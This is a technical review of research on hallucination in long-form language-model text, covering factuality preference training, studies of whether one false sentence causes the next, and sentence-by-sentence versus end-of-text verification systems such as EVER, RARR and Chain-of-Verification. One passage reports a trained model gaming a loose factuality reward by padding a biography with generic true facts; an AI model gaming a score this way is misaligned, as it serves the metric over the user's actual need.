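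DPO compares whole texts, so it also rewards any false sentences in the preferred text and penalizes true sentences in the rejected one, as *Mask-DPO* (2025) points out. The paper proposes applying the training signal sentence by sentence, which would suit a loop like EVER that has already judged each sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each text as factual or not, and uses these labels to correct pairs in which the preference label conflicts with the facts.

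Repaired text may also differ from the model's usual style, and DPO can teach the style along with the facts. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this in models that describe images. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, and two object detectors are used to find the versions that mention things that aren't in the picture. A correct version and a false one form a pair with the same preceding text. The method then adds the correct version to the description and repeats this for the next sentence. On one benchmark, training on these pairs reduced hallucinations by about 92%. Dates and occupations are harder to check than objects in a picture, so the same approach may work less well for biographies.

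A model can also become more factual but less helpful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of its own answers, with the more factual answer preferred. Factual answers tend to be shorter, so they kept the two answers in each pair similar in length; otherwise the model might have learned mainly to write less. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

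Chen and colleagues got a better result with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a score for each. The score rewarded factual precision and improvement over the original model's answer. Precision reached 68.1%, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. In an early experiment with a less careful score, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by briefly calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. FActScore would rate such an answer highly, so the scores for EVER's trained models don't show whether their biographies remained useful.

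## Whether one false sentence causes the next

The checks described so far could also run on a finished text. The main reason to run them after each sentence is error propagation, in which an early false statement makes later ones more likely. The argument has four premises:

1. A sentence is more likely to be false if an earlier one was false.
2. The earlier error is a cause of the later one, because the model continues from its own text.
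3. Repairing the earlier sentence therefore makes the later ones more accurate.
4. This gain is worth the interruption.

Kang and colleagues give error propagation as a reason for EVER's design but do not measure it separately. Varshney and colleagues support the first premise with a count and treat the same count as evidence for the second.

### Errors that occur together

Varshney and colleagues took sentences two to five of each article and noted whether each was false and whether any sentence before it was false. A sentence was false more than half the time if an earlier one was false, and less than half the time otherwise, so errors tend to occur in the same articles.

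Their heading for this result is "Hallucination Causes Further Hallucination", but the count can't establish a cause. The model may simply know little about some subjects and make errors throughout those articles. Suppose it gets every sentence right on a third of the topics. On the other topics each sentence has a 70% chance of being false, whatever came before it. About 47% of all sentences would then be false, which is close to the actual 47.5%. The expected counts per 100 articles would be:

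| | Sentence 2 | Sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False, after an earlier error | 33 | 46 |
| True, after an earlier error | 14 | 20 |
| False, after a clean start | 14 | under 1 |
| True, after a clean start | 39 | 33 |

This reproduces the pattern that Varshney and colleagues found, including the wider gap between the first two rows for later sentences, although no error in it causes another. They avoided obscure topics, which should make the articles more alike, but a model can still be far more accurate about one well-documented person than about another.

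Ko and colleagues call an incorrect answer "derailed" if every sentence from the first false one to the last is false. For Llama 3.1 8B, 26.3% of incorrect answers were derailed on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum, a set of questions that the model answers by combining quotations from several sources. They attribute these derailed answers to error propagation.

However, the definition also counts an answer whose only false sentence is the last one, even though no sentence follows the error. Chance alone would also produce many derailed answers. If an answer has four sentences and each is independently true or false with equal probability, 15 equally likely patterns contain at least one false sentence. In four of them (26.7%), every sentence from the first error onwards is false. With three sentences, the share is three in seven, or 43%. Real error rates and lengths will differ, but without a comparison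 with chance, the figures are not evidence of propagation.

The labels are another weakness. They come from a small model that Ko and colleagues trained on passages where only the final sentence could be false. To identify a derailed answer, the model had to classify sentences that followed false ones, and its training data contained no such sentences.

### Running out of reliable facts

A better test compares facts within the same text, so that differences between subjects matter less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, did this with biographies by GPT-4o. They marked each atomic claim 0 if they found support for it and 1 if they didn't, then calculated how strongly each mark was related to the mark k places later:

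rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark of claim t and x̄ is the average mark for that biography. Because the formula subtracts this average, a biography with errors spread evenly throughout doesn't produce a correlation. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Even the 0.1 may overstate how much one error leads to another, since neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence. If the model invents an award, for example, its name and year will both be wrong.

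Errors also become more common later in a text. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly a biography divides into true facts followed by false ones. For N facts, with sᵢ equal to 1 if fact i has support and 0 otherwise, they looked for the split k that gives the highest value of

½ × [(s₁ + … + sₖ) / k + ((1 − sₖ₊₁) + … + (1 − s_N)) / (N − k)]

A score of 1 means that all the true facts come before the false ones. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 on 500 biographies, and GPT-4 scored about the same. Choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random, so Spataru and colleagues compared the scores with those for shuffled versions of the same facts. The separation was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies. In 37% of them, the best split was within the first tenth of the facts.

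When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims had support at 100 words, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. Errors that propagate from one sentence to the next would produce this drop, but so would a model that starts with the facts it is most likely to get right and then runs out of them. Zhao and colleagues call the second explanation "facts exhaustion" and consider it the main cause.

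They then had the model write about a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the career section (92.5% and 92.3%). The longer early-life sections presumably contained more errors, so if errors spread freely through a text, the career section should have become less accurate.

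In another test, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Covering two topics raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. This fits facts exhaustion, since the model needs fewer facts about each topic, but it doesn't rule out propagation, because an error about someone's childhood may mainly affect other statements about that childhood.

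### Snowballing

The best-known evidence that an error can cause another comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer was always no.
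- Given a list of 12 flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was again always no.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and then explained their answer. If the answer was wrong, an explanation supporting it had to be false too. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about the false claim alone in a new conversation. When asked whether 9677 was divisible by 13, it correctly said no.

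| | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: wrong answers | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% |
| ChatGPT: false claims it recognized | 96.6% | 36.9% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4: wrong answers | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4: false claims it recognized | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% |

On average, ChatGPT recognized about two-thirds of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%.) Lack of knowledge can't easily explain why a model makes a false claim that it rejects when shown the claim alone. More likely, the model made the claim because it was consistent with an answer the model had already given. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, in which words already in the text strengthen the model's association with a false continuation.

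The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. For the primes and flights, the correct answer to the follow-up question was always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have scored well without recognizing anything.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to articles. In these tests the second statement has to justify the first, so if the first is wrong, the second can't be both consistent with it and true. In a biography, a wrong birth year rarely forces the model to write anything false about the person's career. Zhang and colleagues suspect that snowballing also happens in open-ended text, but they didn't test it.

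### Planting an error

To find out whether an error affects what follows, researchers can insert one and have the model continue from both versions. The subject is then the same in both cases, so its obscurity can't explain a difference. Zhao and colleagues did this with the first sentences of GPT-4o's biographies. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of claims with support was:

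| | First sentence | Second sentence | All later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Opening with a planted error | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The second sentence became slightly less accurate, but the later text as a whole did not. This is the most direct evidence that errors in biographies do not propagate strongly, although the planted errors were mild. Most claims in the altered openings were still true, and few later facts depend on an exact date of birth. An error about who the person is, as in the Harry S. Kennedy article, could make far more of the later text false.

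The accuracy figures may also miss a change in what the model wrote. After a planted error, the later sentences contained an average of 58.6 claims instead of 60.4, and Zhao and colleagues note that some details disappeared.

The effect was much larger in a very different task. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models translate a string of DNA letters by a fixed rule that swaps A with T and C with G. The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, not on the model's earlier answers. The researchers corrected wrong letters or corrupted right ones among those a model had already written, then had it write the next letter again.

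On average across the changes tested, corrupting earlier letters lowered the next letter's chance of being right by 23 percentage points, while correcting them raised it by 12. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

Errors can therefore spread even between items that have no logical connection. But in the DNA task, the model has to keep its place in a long string, and its earlier letters probably help it do so. Wrong letters may make it lose its place or apply the wrong rule. A model writing an article doesn't need the previous sentence in the same way to recall where a pitcher was born. Amit and colleagues caution that they placed errors at random, and that a model's own errors may have different effects.

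### Whether reasoning models recover

Models that reason before answering avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues' questions were designed to expose, because they don't have to commit to an answer in the first word. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%. But 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that GPT-4 could identify as false when asked about it separately. In one answer, ChatGPT miscounted the flights out of a city partway through its reasoning and then invented a flight to match the count.

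In a few cases, Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 write that it had made a mistake and revise its answer. They suggest training models on examples where a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the right solution. Prasad and colleagues later tried a version of this idea when they trained Gemma to respond to flagged errors.

Newer reasoning models seem to have the same problem. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across their benchmark, which also includes logic, code and matrix problems. Both kinds did much worse on items that came after many mistakes. This comparison has the same weakness as Varshney and colleagues' count, since a hard problem can cause both the earlier and the later mistakes. It also covers only final answers. A model may correct many errors in its reasoning before it answers, and the results would not include those corrections.

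### Whether a repair improves the rest

Even if errors spread, repairing one might not undo the damage. In the DNA task, corrections helped only about half as much as corruptions hurt. The closest evidence for ordinary text comes from Prasad and colleagues, who found that leaving visible corrections in the text reduced later hallucinations. A silent repair may help less.

Spataru and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 70B return to accurate statements by letting it query Atlas, a smaller model with access to retrieved documents, as it wrote. With one query per biography, 43.9% of facts were supported, compared with 44.6% with none. Unlimited queries raised this to 54.4%, but the biographies had fewer than half as many facts, and stopping the model early gave better accuracy at a similar length. The experiment doesn't directly test whether correcting a false sentence prevents later ones, because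 it left the false sentences already in the text uncorrected. Many of Llama's queries were also unnecessary, and it handled Atlas's mistakes badly.

The 2023 methods don't settle the matter either. When they repair a sentence, they have also just searched the web, and the search results may help with later sentences if they remain in the prompt. A researcher could isolate the effect of the repair as follows:

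1. Have a current model write articles on many subjects, and find the first false sentence in each by hand.
2. Prepare three versions of the text up to that point. One keeps the false sentence, one corrects it, and one rewords it but keeps the error. The third version shows whether rewriting alone makes a difference.
3. Have the model continue each version several times, without search results and without any sign that someone has edited the text.
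4. Have people check the new claims without knowing which version they came from.
5. Count true and false claims separately, so that a version can't seem more accurate just because the model wrote less.

For each article, the effect of correcting a false sentence is the error rate in the text written after the false sentence minus the error rate in the text written after the corrected one. Both continuations are about the same subject, so the subject's obscurity can't explain the difference.

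The researcher should also separate later claims that depend on the repaired fact from those that don't. A claim about Rick Mahler's childhood in Florida depends on his birthplace, for example, while the name of his first team does not. An average over all claims could miss a large effect on the few that depend on the error.

Such a test would need many articles because current models make few errors. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4% would take about 7,000 claims for each version, or roughly 115 biographies of 60 claims each. It would take more if errors cluster.

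### How much the interruption could gain

Zhao and colleagues' correlation gives a rough upper limit for biographies. Suppose that an error raises the chance of an error in the next claim by d and has no effect beyond that. If q is the error rate after a true claim, the overall error rate r satisfies

r = q + d × r

The term d × r is the part due to propagation, so propagation's share of all errors is d. With a correlation of 0.1, propagation would account for at most a tenth of the errors, even if the whole correlation were causal. For a model with an error rate of 3.7%, like gpt-5-thinking on the FActScore prompts without search, that is less than 0.4 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit of checking would then come from repairing the errors themselves, which a program can also do after the text is finished.

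The gain should be much larger when each step relies on the one before, as in a calculation or a search for connecting flights. Articles also contain some facts that later sentences rely on, especially the identity of the subject. A developer could interrupt the model to check those facts and check the rest at the end.

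## How verifying a finished response differs

Most programs that check long answers wait until the model has finished. FActScore and SAFE only grade the text, while RARR and Chain-of-Verification also correct it. All four share steps with the sentence-by-sentence methods, but working on a finished text changes what they can notice and still fix.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built an automatic grader because paying people to check a single biography cost about $4. It works as follows:

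1. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, splits the biography into atomic claims. ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 claims per sentence on average.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
3. A judging model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the words "True or False?" The program compares the probabilities of the two answers, or reads the written answer if the model doesn't reveal probabilities.
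4. In some versions, the claim must also pass another test. The program hides each token of the claim in turn and measures how well a different model can fill it in by looking up phrases in the reference text.

This grader doesn't write validation questions. Min and colleagues tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the answer with the expected one, but this worked less well because they couldn't control what the model asked. The sentence-by-sentence methods give the model less freedom because each yes/no question has to test a particular concept.

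The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of the method.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) checks facts against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a language model splits the answer into facts, issues a search query for each, and reasons about the results in several steps. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the model then labels each fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Searching the web lets SAFE grade answers about recent events and subjects that an encyclopedia doesn't cover.

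The researchers who developed SAFE also wanted to penalize answers that are too short. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that their score, F1@K, combines precision with a measure of recall based on the length people prefer. For S supported and N unsupported facts, where K is the number of supported facts a reader would want, the formulas are

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

FActScore measures the share of a response's facts that are supported, so the one-line answer "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general" gets 100%. F1@K also measures whether the response contains enough supported facts, with K as the target number. If K is 64, the same answer gets about 3%. F1@K makes sense only for a complete text, because an unfinished one may still reach K.

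### RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) designed RARR to correct text from any model while changing as little as possible. Kang and colleagues call this system RRAR. One worked example in its prompts is a passage stating that a sleeper's breathing switches between nostrils every 45 minutes.

1. PaLM, a Google model, writes questions covering the whole passage, including how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times, and the program pools the questions.
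2. The program searches Google for each question and retrieves five pages. It cuts them into overlapping excerpts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant one.
3. PaLM states how the passage would answer the question and how the excerpt would. Here the answers are 45 minutes and two hours, so they disagree.
4. PaLM identifies the words that need to change and rewrites the passage. The program rejects very large edits, such as those that change more than half the text.
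5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next question, starting from the edited passage.
6. It selects up to five excerpts to show the reader as evidence.

The limit on edits matters because a program could make any text fully supported by replacing it with a copy of a web page. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original remains:

preservation = max(1 − edit distance / length of the original, 0)

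The edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old text into the new one. If human judges decide that the edit changed the purpose of the text, the score is zero.

RARR's questions are mostly open-ended, which can affect what the search finds. One passage said that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues searched for the sentence itself, they found an article that made the same claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. The yes/no questions in the sentence-by-sentence methods contain the claim, so searching with them may also favour pages that repeat it.

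RARR edits only when the evidence disagrees with the text, so it tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. EVER would rewrite a sentence containing such a claim.

### Chain-of-Verification

The experiments on lists by Dhuliawala and colleagues, described earlier, tested parts of a method called Chain-of-Verification. In its most elaborate version, one model does all the work:

1. It drafts a complete response.
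2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. These prompts can run in parallel.
4. For each question, another prompt compares the answer with the draft and looks for inconsistencies.
5. The model writes a new response using the draft and the results of the comparison.

The comparison in step 4 can go wrong even when every fact is right. To illustrate the comparison, Dhuliawala and colleagues imagine a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The model generates a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836, which they say should count as an inconsistency. Both dates are correct, because Texas was independent for nine years before it joined the United States, so a model that followed this example would flag an inconsistency that doesn't exist.

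The method also uses no outside evidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields where the facts change often. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest adding a search to step 3.

### Faster and more selective successors

A grader that calls a model and a search engine for every claim is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues name two systems from 2025 that simplify the process. VeriFastScore trains one model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass. FastFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model's confidence in the verdict is already high. Wang and colleagues' own system, ElementCheck (2026), checks in detail only the sentences with a complicated structure.

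*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) presents FIDES, an editing method that splits an answer into separate facts, then searches for evidence and revises them. Most of these shortcuts would also work in a sentence-by-sentence loop, but a single pass over all the claims saves the most when there are many.

### What a checker can notice

A model-written, ten-sentence biography of Rick Mahler would contain about 33 concepts, based on the average of 3.27 per sentence that Varshney and colleagues found.

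Suppose also that sentence 2 gives his year of birth as 1950, and sentence 9 says he was 25 when he first played in the major leagues in 1979. These statements can't all be true. With the finished text, a program can compare them, look up the dates and correct sentence 2. A sentence checker could notice the conflict when it reaches sentence 9, but by then the reader may have seen sentence 2, and the model has written six more sentences after it. The 2023 methods would probably miss the conflict, because their validation questions don't include the earlier sentences. FActScore would probably miss it too, even though it has the whole text, because it judges each claim separately.

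A later sentence can also clarify an earlier one. Suppose sentence 4 says that Mahler was the starting pitcher on opening day, and sentence 5 explains that this was in 1982. A checker that runs before sentence 5 is written can't determine which season to look up. EVER might then flag sentence 4 as lacking enough information and rewrite it, even though sentence 5 would have supplied the year.

Omissions are harder to detect with either approach. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. A checker that runs after each sentence shouldn't flag this, because the explanation might come next. A checker with the finished text could detect that the explanation is missing, but FActScore doesn't measure omissions. F1@K would penalize the biography for being short without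 identifying the gap. To find it, a program would need a separate step that determines what the biography should have covered.

### What a correction can change

Only a checker that runs between sentences can influence what the model writes next. A program that corrects the finished text has to fix the mistake and also find every sentence that relied on it.

When RARR corrects a fact, it doesn't also correct the conclusions that depend on it. In one test, RARR was given the claim that the cartoon character Homer Simpson needs only one hand to count to five because he has five fingers. It correctly changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough.

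Human labels in Min and colleagues' data can be used to estimate roughly how often claims depend on earlier mistakes. Annotators marked a claim irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim or had nothing to do with the prompt, and the latter was rare for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Irrelevant claims made up 14% of all claims from InstructGPT and 10% of those from ChatGPT, or about a quarter of the claims that failed. That is more than the earlier estimate that propagation causes at most a tenth of the errors in biographies, but many of these claims may come from the same sentence as the mistake they depend on. Rewriting that sentence would remove them too, even after the text is complete, so the share of errors that an earlier correction could prevent is probably well below a quarter.

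A program can also deal with dependent sentences by having the model rewrite the whole response, as Chain-of-Verification does. Ko and colleagues compared their separate repairs of each sentence with a method that rewrites the full answer if any sentence is false. For the question about *Foyle's War*, the full rewrite was orderly and mentioned the marriage once, while the separate repairs repeated it. But the full rewrite still called the programme a BBC series, an error the separate repairs had corrected to ITV. Rewriting everything can also introduce errors into sentences that were already right.

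### Delay and display

Suppose the program checks all the concepts in a round in parallel, and each round takes four seconds. Checking after each of the ten sentences would add 40 seconds, while checking all 33 concepts at the end would add only four. If the program checked the concepts one at a time, either approach would add 132 seconds. Varshney and colleagues checked concepts one at a time because some machines can't run many processes at once.

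Having to fix errors reduces the advantage of checking a response only after it is finished. RARR can search for all its evidence in parallel, but it has to edit in sequence because each edit starts from the text the previous one left. Chain-of-Verification has to write the response a second time.

The time until the reader sees something can matter more than the total. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second, so that an average sentence takes about half a second. If every sentence passes, the biography would appear as follows:

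| When the program checks | First sentence appears | Last sentence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| After each sentence | 4.5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| After every five sentences | 6.5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Once, at the end | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |

For a text this short, a program that holds back the whole response shows all ten sentences at the moment when the sentence-by-sentence version shows its second. But someone who reads 240 words per minute takes nearly five seconds to read an average sentence, so the sentence-by-sentence version still arrives about as fast as they can read it. For a report of 200 sentences, the reader would see nothing for 104 seconds if the program held back the whole text, but would get a checked first sentence after 4.5 seconds if it checked each sentence before writing the next. If another program needs the complete report before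 it can start work, only the total time matters.

A developer can avoid the wait by showing the text immediately and correcting it afterwards, but the reader may copy a wrong date or act on it before the correction appears. This is a particular problem for a voice assistant, which can't delete a sentence it has already spoken.

### Writing ahead

A program can reduce the delay by checking each sentence while the model writes the next one. If the sentence passes, the next one is ready. If it fails, the program repairs it, discards the sentence that followed and has the model write that sentence again.

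Ko and colleagues propose running the checks and repairs alongside the writing, but they couldn't run the models simultaneously in their experiments. They estimate that the user would notice only the delay for the last sentence:

delay = max(time to check a sentence, average time spent on repairs per sentence)

The formula underestimates the time when the last sentence fails, because the program has to check that sentence before repairing it, so the two times add up. It also leaves out the time to replace sentences that the model based on a faulty one. Keeping those sentences would save this time but lose the main benefit of checking while the model writes.

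Overlapping the two tasks saves little time when the model writes much faster than the program checks. With the times assumed above, writing one sentence ahead would shorten the total from 45 seconds to 40.5. To save more, the model would have to write further ahead. It could have written nine sentences by the time the first check finished, but if the first sentence failed, the program would have to discard the other eight.

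Frequent false alarms would waste most of this work. At the rates that Varshney and colleagues measured for web search, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's sentences would fail the check, so the program would usually throw away the sentence written ahead. Even if a newer model got only 5% of its sentences wrong, the same check would flag about half of all its sentences. The program could waste less by keeping the next sentence whenever a repair changed only the wording, but it would need a reliable way to recognize such repairs.

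With a very accurate checker, the model could write the whole biography before the program checked any of it. The program would then check all ten sentences in parallel and repair the first false one, and the model would still write the later sentences from the corrected text. If only sentence 3 was false and the new sentences were all correct, the biography would be ready after 16.5 seconds plus the time for the repair. Assuming the checks are independent, ten true sentences would all pass about nine times in ten if each had a 99% chance of passing, but almost never if each had a 52% chance, as in 2023.

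### Checking by section

Checking after each section is a compromise between checking every sentence and checking only at the end. *RH-RAG* (Singh, August 2026) describes a system that does this while writing reports from confidential documents, for organizations that can't send them to a cloud service. It runs models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary graphics cards and checks claims against the organization's documents instead of the web.

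1. A model reads summaries of the documents and plans the sections, with search terms for each.
2. It writes one section using the plan, the passages found with those search terms and two summaries of the report so far. One summary covers the previous section in a sentence or two, and the other covers everything written up to that point.
3. The program removes sentences that serve only style or transition, and a model splits the rest into claims. The program retrieves five passages for each claim, and a smaller model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.
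4. If at least 80% of the claims have support, the program accepts the section. Otherwise it searches again for evidence on the failed claims, and a model revises the sentences that contain them. This can happen up to three times.
5. The program updates the summaries and moves on to the next section.

The checker can consider clarifications that come later in the same section, and corrections can still influence the sections that follow. The 80% threshold weakens both benefits. A section with ten claims passes unchanged even if the documents contradict two of them, and those errors may then enter the summaries the model uses for the rest of the report.

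Raising the threshold to 90% improved the average faithfulness scores slightly, but it also caused the checker to reject valid claims in legal texts because their wording didn't appear in the retrieved passages. The resulting revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate. A better rule might be to revise every contradicted claim and apply the threshold only to claims that lack evidence.

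Singh also tested how much of the earlier sections the model needs. Without any earlier text, it dropped or contradicted facts from those sections. With the full text, the small models did worse on long documents, so the summaries worked best. But the checks cover only the sections, so a mistake in summarizing a correct section could still cause errors in later ones.

The sections don't have to be equally long. Checking the opening sentence of the Mahler biography separately and the other nine together would take two rounds and about 13 seconds in total.

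## What the comparisons have measured

The 2023 experiments compared whole systems, so their results mix the effect of the timing of the checks with the effects of searching more, deleting more and possibly writing less. To measure how much checking between sentences adds, a researcher would give two programs the same writing model, evidence and repair prompt, and vary only when the checks run.

### The loop on GPT-3.5

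The share of false sentences in GPT-3.5's articles fell from 47.5% to 14.5% with the full loop. Varshney and colleagues found fewer errors in every category they counted, including dates, numbers and claims without evidence. However, they did not run the same checks on finished articles for comparison.

The earlier figures for detection (86% of false sentences caught) and repair (57.6% of those fixed, about 1.5% of true sentences made false) allow a rough estimate of the result. If a program applied these steps once to finished articles, the share of false sentences would be

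0.475 × (1 − 0.86 × 0.576) + 0.525 × 0.015 ≈ 0.25

The loop did about ten percentage points better than this. For it to reach 14.5% with the same checks, only about 27% of GPT-3.5's sentences must have been false before repair, instead of 47.5%.

Some of that improvement may come from stopping error propagation. But a repaired sentence also adds facts from the search results to the prompt, so the model had more information to continue from as well as fewer mistakes. The labelling may have contributed too, since the researchers judged the sentences themselves and don't report hiding which ones came from the loop. The 25% estimate is also uncertain because the samples differed, with 71% of the flagged sentences false in the repair test and 62% in the detection test.

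A smaller test used Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, for every step. Among 50 sentences from ten topics, the number of false ones fell from 28 (56%) to 9 (18%).

Varshney and colleagues also tried 50 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. One is about the city where the mortgage company founded by Dan Gilbert has its headquarters. The model has to identify the company as Quicken Loans before it can name Detroit, so a mistake about the company would lead to a mistake about the city.

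| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54% |
| With worked examples | 50% |
| With results of one search for the question | 38% |
| With worked examples and the loop | 26% |

The loop's lead over a single search is six questions out of 50, which could be chance. The loop also had better evidence. The original question doesn't name Quicken Loans, so a search for that question may not find the company's headquarters. Once the model has written the first step, the loop can search for the company by name. A program that checks the finished answer could also search by name.

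The largest gain was on the 50 questions with false assumptions, where wrong answers fell from 76% with search results alone to 24%. The program checked and corrected these questions before the model answered them, for example by changing "Why does Mars have three moons?" to ask about two moons. The result is evidence for checking a question's assumptions, but not for or against interrupting an answer to check it.

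### EVER against other systems

Kang and colleagues compared EVER with more alternatives. The table gives the FActScores of 183 biographies, in percent:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search or checks | 36.8 | 40.3 | 71.8 |
| EVER, checking from memory | 46.7 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| RARR, correcting the finished text with search | 37.8 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| EVER, searching after each sentence | 76.9 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
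| Search before writing, no checks | 79.4 | 79.9 | 92.7 |
| EVER, searching before writing and after each sentence | 86.4 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

Most of EVER's lead over RARR probably comes from how much evidence reached the text, rather than from checking during writing. With GPT-3.5, EVER scored 94.5% and RARR 74.3%. A search before writing, with no checks, scored 92.7%, achieving more than nine-tenths of EVER's gain over the unaided model. With the two Llama models, the search alone did slightly better than EVER's checks alone.

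Other differences favoured EVER. It searches for evidence on every concept and, unlike RARR, rewrites sentences that merely lack support. FActScore counts unsupported claims as errors and grades against Wikipedia, which is probably among the first results when EVER searches Google for a person. Kang and colleagues ran RARR with a different search service and models from the original, and they don't report adjusting its prompts for these changes.

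The comparison with Chain-of-Verification is closer in method, because neither system used outside evidence. With Llama 1 65B, EVER scored 72.9%, Chain-of-Verification 71.4% and the model alone 55.9%. Kang and colleagues took the last two figures from the Chain-of-Verification paper, so the prompts and grading may have differed. Even a different way of splitting biographies into claims can change the score. The 1.5-point gap between EVER and Chain-of-Verification is also small for 183 biographies. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about two points.

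Kang and colleagues also do not report how long the biographies were. In the test of GPT-4o described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found a four-point difference between 100-word and 500-word biographies. A difference in length could therefore explain the whole lead over Chain-of-Verification, but not the 20-point lead over RARR.

The best evidence for EVER comes from adding it to a system that already searched before writing. The share of unsupported claims fell from 7.3% to 4.2% with GPT-3.5 and from 20.6% to 13.6% with Llama 2 7B. Even this comparison had no arm that combined the initial search with a check of the finished text.

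EVER's checks can also undo the harm from bad search results. On the TriviaQA questions, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% right from memory but only 71.3% when it received passages from the dataset, which were often irrelevant or misleading. With EVER's checks added, it declined to answer 5.3% of the questions and got about 78% right, only slightly more than from memory.

### Reasoning questions and running times

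Error propagation is most likely to matter when each step depends on the one before. Kang and colleagues tested this on 500 HotpotQA questions, which the model answered step by step. CRITIC checks and corrects the whole chain of reasoning after the model has written it. IRCoT searches between steps but doesn't check them.

| Method | Exact answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search or checks | 32.6% | not given |
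| EVER, checking from memory | 34.7% | 73.6 |
| RARR | 34.5% | not given |
| CRITIC | 40.3% | 83.8 |
| EVER, searching after each step | 42.3% | 86.9 |
| IRCoT | 48.4% | 67.2 |
| EVER, searching before writing and after each step | 51.4% | 62.8 |

EVER's lead over CRITIC is only ten questions out of 500, and the CRITIC score comes from another paper. Kang and colleagues suggest that EVER did better because it corrects each step before writing the next. But RARR and CRITIC both work on finished text, and their scores differ by 5.8 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between CRITIC and EVER. Other details of a system seem to matter more here than when it makes corrections.

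IRCoT gave more answers that were exactly right than the version of EVER that searched only to check. Their F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, were nearly equal at 57.8 and 58.1. Searching to help the model write the next step can evidently be as useful as searching to check the last one.

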